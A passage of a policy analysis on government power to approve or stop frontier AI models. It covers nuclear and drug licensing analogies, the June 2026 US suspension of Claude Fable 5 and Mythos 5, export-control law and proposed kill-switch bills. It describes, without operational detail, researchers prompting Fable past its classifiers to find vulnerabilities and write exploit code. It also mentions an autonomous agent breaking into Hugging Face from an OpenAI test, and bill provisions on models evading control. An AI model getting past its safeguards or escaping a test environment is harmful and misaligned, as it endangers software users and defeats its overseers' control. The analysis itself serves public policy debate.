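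Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first American reactor to go through the whole process. Its owners received the licence in February 2012. During construction, NRC inspectors found safety-related electrical cables that had not been properly separated, and the builder had to correct the work. On 3 August 2022, the NRC found that the reactor had met all 398 items on its final list. Workers loaded fuel in October, and the reactor entered commercial service in July 2023, about seven years late. The cost of Unit 3 and its twin, Unit 4, had risen from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

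With that much money spent, one might expect the NRC to feel pressure to approve. A finished plant is harder to refuse than a planned one, even for a regulator that ignores sunk costs (money that nobody can recover), as economists usually advise. Suppose a plant costs $15 billion to build and is worth $18 billion once it runs. Refusing permission before construction costs society $3 billion of net benefit. Refusing after construction costs $18 billion, because the $15 billion is gone either way.

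Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the plant is unsafe. Under the earlier formula, *qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, refusal before construction is justified when the harm from an unsafe plant exceeds $27 billion. After construction, the harm has to exceed $162 billion. The same evidence of danger could therefore justify refusing a project before construction but not after, even if no one gives in to lobbying.

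Two features of the nuclear process soften this effect. The listed tests are specific, so a failure usually leads to repairs rather than refusal, as it did with Vogtle's cables. The plant also has no customers yet, so the NRC can wait for repairs without cutting anyone off. Under the older two-step system, large sunk costs didn't guarantee operation either. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio over poor quality control, when the plant was almost finished. Faced with expensive repairs, the owners abandoned the reactor and converted the site to burn coal.

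Training a frontier model before the regulator approves its release also creates a large sunk cost, which raises the regulator's loss from a late refusal. But while a reactor without fuel can't generate electricity or release radiation, a trained model is useful to its developer, and to anyone who steals it, before any release. An AI licence modelled on Vogtle's would therefore also have to restrict internal use and require strong security from the start.

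### How well drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, doubts that its methods would transfer easily to frontier AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that approval regulation works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

Conditional approval of drugs relies partly on having a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who take it. Developers and customers can keep altering an AI model, so it's hard to say when it needs a new approval, or whether what is learned from an incident with one version applies to another. The company that deploys a model may also not be the one that trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly.

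The terms of an approval can reduce this problem but not solve it. They can list the modifications that need new permission, as Northmoor's did when they excluded the final model from the permission for the tested one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company also avoids some arguments about whether a modified model counts as a new one. It helps less with published weights, because the people who modify them may have no connection to the company.

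Deep uncertainty about harm is a more serious objection. Drug regulators know many of the injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell argue that people may not be able to assign probabilities to the dangers of frontier AI, or even list them all. Tests in which experts attack a model, like the stress tests that supervisors run on banks, tend to cover disasters that someone has already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

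This objection applies especially to conditional approval. A safety test before an AI model's release works like a surrogate measure, because its result should predict whether the model will behave safely in real use. Oncologists can check their surrogates by waiting to see how long patients live, but waiting is a poor way to check for rare catastrophes. An unsafe model with a 2% chance of causing one in its first year would have a 98% chance of getting through that year without doing so. A clean record therefore could not confirm that a model will never help someone cause an epidemic, even though it could confirm that the model rarely gives bad medical advice.

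AI risks can also spread beyond the company that holds the permission. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that someone will seize it and use it for something else. But an unreleased AI model is worth stealing, and a developer in a country with weaker rules can build a similar one, so refusing a release may not remove all of the danger.

Carpenter and Ezell also question whether a regulator could see what AI developers are doing. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registered products, and insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market by refusing to pay for them. AI developers can do much of their testing privately and publish little of it. Even drug regulation falls short. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments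 to run further studies.

They offer several replies to their own critique. Cloud companies can observe large training runs because those runs use so much computing power, and high costs may keep the number of frontier developers small enough to supervise. A company that expects to seek many more approvals also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. This is as true of an AI developer as of a drug company, unless the developer believes that a single model will determine who wins the AI race.

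Carpenter and Ezell's main reply is that the FDA didn't begin with its present powers. Under the 1906 food and drug law, the government could inspect most drugs and remove them only after they had reached the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove effectiveness until 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made the stricter system possible. AI regulation might develop the same way, starting with incident reports and simpler testing requirements and adding approval once the tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell admit that under this gradual approach, the most severe harms could occur before regulators have learned how to prevent them.

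## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stepped in after a frontier model was already on sale, much as the 1906 law had let it do with drugs. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. It brought Fable back on 1 July, after changing the model's safeguards and making several promises to the government. This is the clearest case so far of a government taking back access to a frontier model, although the two sides had not agreed on any terms beforehand.

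### From release to shutdown

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. By the company's account, Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable's safeguards have to keep that ability from the public. They rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

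According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Accounts differ on whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic claimed it had explicit approval to deploy Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing before release and ruled out mandatory licensing, so officials had no formal approval to give.

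Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and the supplier of much of its computing power, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

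On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern Time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

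### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. Under US export-control law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use such a letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule and invite comments, as American agencies usually do when making rules. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

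Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that those letters concerned sales to specific customers, while the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national worldwide. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. The models would stay unavailable to foreigners unless Commerce acted again, so delay now hurt Anthropic.

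The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it restricted access by nationality, regardless of where a person lived, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time to distinguish, for example, a German engineer in Chicago from her American colleague. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone.

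According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Dario Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and realised that it would mean taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The government thus used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans too. The rule also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

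### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the control after he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious.

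Anthropic described a much smaller problem, writing that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

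Anthropic's comparison shows that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not very dangerous. The same technique might still have obtained something worse, and that possibility is the better argument for the government's caution. An administration official said that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. On that view, a flaw in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, because it could expose more dangerous abilities. But Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government published no evidence that it did. The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests.

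The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially said it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Both could be partly right. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable when asked, but it may still have been willing to repair it, and no company could have built and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes. Anthropic could have paused access while it investigated, and the first source said that either fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order.

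According to the White House, the administration had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side says it withdrew the company's access without being threatened. In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos while discussing the Fable jailbreak. If the administration's actual concern was access to Mythos, repairing Fable would have done little to address it.

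Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. However, Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in Anthropic's suit there. The White House said the dispute was unrelated to the June order. Outsiders had little way to check whether that was true, because there was no published standard to compare the order against.

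### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further fixes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

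The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well Fable would withstand a new technique. Users are notified when Fable blocks a request, which then goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often, which inconveniences ordinary programmers. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified an emergency shutdown, unless officials wanted something beyond strong safeguards.

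Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its other partners, including foreign ones.

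The company published four commitments along with the news:

- It would give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response.
- It would set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
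- It would work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry, alongside its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks.

Not all of this cooperation came from the shutdown, since some of it continued nearly two years of earlier work. But Lutnick made cooperation a term of the models' return. In his letter of 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work diligently with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who reported on the letter for Reuters, wrote that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

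The part about broken commitments is a condition subsequent, but the part about changed circumstances is much broader because it would let Commerce withdraw the models even if Anthropic kept every promise. The commitments are also hard to enforce fairly. An inspector could check whether Anthropic had reported a particular attack, but could hardly judge whether it had worked "diligently" on a protocol that nobody had yet written.

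### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law plainly covers sending a controlled machine abroad. It can also cover showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user, however, receives only answers. The weights stay on the servers that run the model. Whether Commerce could restrict such a user depends on what it was controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

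| What Commerce controls | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Most answers are harmless, so a total ban needs further justification |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

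Only control over any use matches what the government did, and it is the hardest to defend. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

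Commerce could reply that letting people use a model gives away more than letting them use other software. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, giving access starts to look like handing over the technology.

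Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that this argument fits poorly with how the rules treat ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people write and read, can be a deemed export. Giving them the object code, which a computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation arguably shouldn't make a chat with a model one. The comparison would be weaker if distillation recovered far more of a model's ability than reverse engineering recovers of a program.

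Even if remote use is an export, Commerce still had to justify a worldwide ban. Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services, but only those of listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave some support to this concern, but it found no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners regardless of country. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision before.

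One customer, Legion, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion said that losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic thanked the administration for trying to resolve the matter quickly. It had reason to be careful, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the government could hinder the sale.

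Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped its claims within about a week of the controls ending, so the suit ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export. A short suspension is hard to test in court because the government can lift it before a judge decides and later use the same disputed power against someone else.

### The request to OpenAI

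While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. Lutnick told Sam Altman that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

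OpenAI agreed, and began the limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The government approved preview customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found the criteria for approval unclear. CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later.

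Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that turned down an informal request. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process.

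The order to Anthropic probably made OpenAI less likely to refuse, without being the only reason it agreed. The timing is consistent with pressure from the order, but OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order was issued, and a limited preview of a powerful new model was not unusual for the company.

For the developers, the main difference between the two cases was timing. OpenAI waited 13 days to release a model the public had never used. Anthropic's Fable was suspended for 19 days after customers had started to build on it, and the dispute reached the courts and Congress. Both companies changed their releases to suit officials, so the government got cooperation with less disruption by asking before launch.

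### Withdrawal without a published requirement

Makena stayed on sale for four and a half years after its trial ended, whereas Anthropic switched Fable off less than five hours after receiving an order. Anthropic could act that quickly because the model was hosted and no customer held a copy of the weights. It also depends on the US government's goodwill and had strong reason to obey a letter threatening prosecution.

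The shutdown was also unusually easy for the government to order. Fable was popular but only three days old, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could return to a model they had used the week before. The case is good evidence that a government will withdraw a new model, but weaker evidence that it would withdraw an established one.

Defenders of the order can point out that Amodei had asked for something similar in an essay earlier that month. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in one of four areas, including cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that officials acted on a third-party report about one of those areas. They also moved quickly both to suspend the models and to restore access, as a Commerce spokesman stressed when Mythos partly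 returned after two weeks. Some emergency power is hard to avoid, and even Northmoor's detailed terms let the agency suspend access at once.

Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and the government provided very little. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of a licensing system because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call. That may be true, but less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, which left little time to test the reported technique.

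Officials publicly gave different conditions for restoring Fable. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could not do for it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a better attitude might be enough if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order.

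These gaps limit what we can learn from the case about conditional approval. Anthropic could not have met the government's requirement before 12 June because it didn't know what the requirement was, and it built the new classifier only after it lost access. Other developers could learn from the episode that they should consult officials early and avoid irritating them, but not how strong a safeguard has to be. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

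## Laws and bills that let a government stop a model

Congress had never passed a law on stopping a dangerous AI model when the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, and it still hadn't by early December. The European Union has such a law, and several American bills would create one. These laws and bills differ on what must go wrong before a government can act, who decides, how much evidence they need, how long the stop lasts, and how the developer gets its access back.

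### The European Union's power of withdrawal

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without approval but has a continuing duty to document it. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

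Under Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with its duties or take measures against a systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Only a request for risk measures requires the Commission's own evaluation to have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and the article sets no separate test for withdrawal. The Commission would still have to respect the general EU principle of proportionality, which favours a milder step where that would be enough.

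The Act defines systemic risk broadly and without numbers. The definition covers significant effects that can spread widely, whether on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk without putting anyone's life at risk.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a developer that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. If that company expected to earn €4 billion from European customers during a long dispute, it might prefer to pay the fine, unless it thought the Commission would fine it again.

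The Commission can also settle a case. It may open a "structured dialogue" before making a request, and if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The developer then keeps selling the model while it does the work, as it would under a condition subsequent. Article 93 sets no deadline for the work, no maximum length for a withdrawal and no procedure for bringing a model back, so the Commission would have to write those terms. In early December the power was four months old, and it was too early to tell how strictly the Commission would use it.

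### American law in force

The executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit their models for a government review of up to 30 days, but gives officials no power to stop a release. It also calls for criteria to identify "covered frontier models" with advanced hacking abilities. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, because a developer that stays out risks sudden export controls. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

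Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. OpenAI says Illinois' SB 315 shares requirements with the other two laws.

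These laws can punish a developer for hiding a danger, but they don't set up a procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model. After all three states had passed their laws, ARI wrote that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A developer could accurately report that its safeguards were weak, release the model anyway, and still comply.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

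The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

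The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" one that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

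- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This threshold may be lower than it sounds. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the deaths arguably don't have to be imminent. A model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years might already present such a risk. The threshold is high in another respect, because the harm must come from a single incident. A model that helped criminals commit 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each would not meet it, despite causing $2 billion in losses.

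The Act also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This would weaken Anthropic's June defence that its competitors' models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic could still argue that help anyone can get from a competitor is "publicly available", and so falls outside the first item on the list.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to correct the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can act first but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to correct the problem. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons behind it. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the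 Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

If the Act had been in force when Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable, and Anthropic had quickly asked for a hearing, the timetable for a provisional order and one final order might have looked like this:

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce serves a provisional order. |
| 15 June | Anthropic applies for a hearing. It has until 22 June to do so. |
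| 15 July | The Secretary's time to hold the hearing and rule on it runs out. |
| 21 July | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse. |
| 19 October | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it. |

Without a hearing, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Fable returned after 19 days, so the Act would not necessarily have shortened the suspension, but it would have put an end date on every order.

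Here, if the Secretary does nothing, the prohibition lapses rather than the permission, and the developer regains access. This prevents an inattentive agency from blocking a safe model indefinitely, but a justified order could also lapse because the agency missed a deadline. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

The terms for regaining access are the best part of the text. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic had no such list of criteria and corrective actions in June. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the criteria, and must answer an application to lift it within 14 days.

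The Secretary could also issue an order narrower than a shutdown, either restricting certain users or uses or forbidding deployment unless the developer keeps specified safeguards running. An order would automatically cover modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by slightly changing the weights. It would also cover later models trained largely on the model's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

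Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, which is modest for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. The threat of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates one would probably matter more.

The Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June order, since the Commerce Secretary could have cited foreign military use as his reason instead. The power covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, even though better methods will let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

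### Shutdown after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

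An incident that has already happened is easier to prove than a prediction, and a loss of control could justify a shutdown before it killed anyone. But DHS might have to wait for some harm before ordering a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working kill switch and $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order.

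Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing.

The bill may also fail to cover new models. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers only systems that took over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the government counted each model's income separately, the bill wouldn't cover a newly released model, because that model would have no income from the previous year. Fable, for example, was three days old when Commerce acted. DHS's cybersecurity agency would write the detailed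 coverage rules and could perhaps close this gap by treating successive models as one system.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government's testing body, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it didn't finish testing by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

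The developer would therefore have to submit its model for testing, but the model would not have to pass. The deadline reasonably prevents an agency from blocking a model by ignoring it, but it also rewards a developer whose model is slow or difficult to test. Khan observes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. An unfavourable result could still warn customers or prompt officials to use another power. It could also support a lawsuit after an accident, since the blueprint relies on legal liability for severe harms. Khan notes, however, that the blueprint states the liability rule as a single principle and leaves the details to Congress.

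OpenAI's blueprint would also replace the state laws with a federal framework. Khan warns that Congress could pass such a framework quickly, while CAISI was still working out how to measure risks such as loss of control. Developers might then face neither the state duties nor a working federal test for several years.

Anthropic's June framework was much stricter. Khan describes a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. This would be close to conditional approval, because failing the test would be enough for a developer to lose the right to deploy, even if no disaster was near.

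Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to lawmakers in October, appears to set a higher bar. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one.

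Outside evaluators would examine developers regularly and report any such risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The June framework covered developers of very large models if they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A spokesperson for Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in its framework. Both include testing, independent evaluation and a way to block deployments, but a right to block models that fail a test is broader than a right to ask a judge to stop an imminent disaster. Anthropic spent nearly three weeks under a government suspension between the two documents, so it had good reason to want more protection, as well as a commercial interest in getting it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the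 draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Emergency stops and conditional approvals

The table compares the three powers on which the most detail is public.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of the developer's duties, or a systemic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | Imminent risk with the same harm threshold but fewer causes |
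| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Proof | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk measures; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | Preliminary determination, then a written finding backed by adequate evidence | Enough to persuade the judge; exact standard not public |
| Length of stop | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not public |
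| Regaining access | No set procedure | Meet the criteria stated in the order; answer within 14 days | Not public |

Of the three powers, only the European one lets a government withdraw a model because its developer has broken an ordinary safety duty. That makes it the closest to a conditional approval, particularly when the Commission has accepted a binding promise. It still lacks most of the terms such an approval needs, including a specific requirement and a date on which the developer loses access if it hasn't complied.

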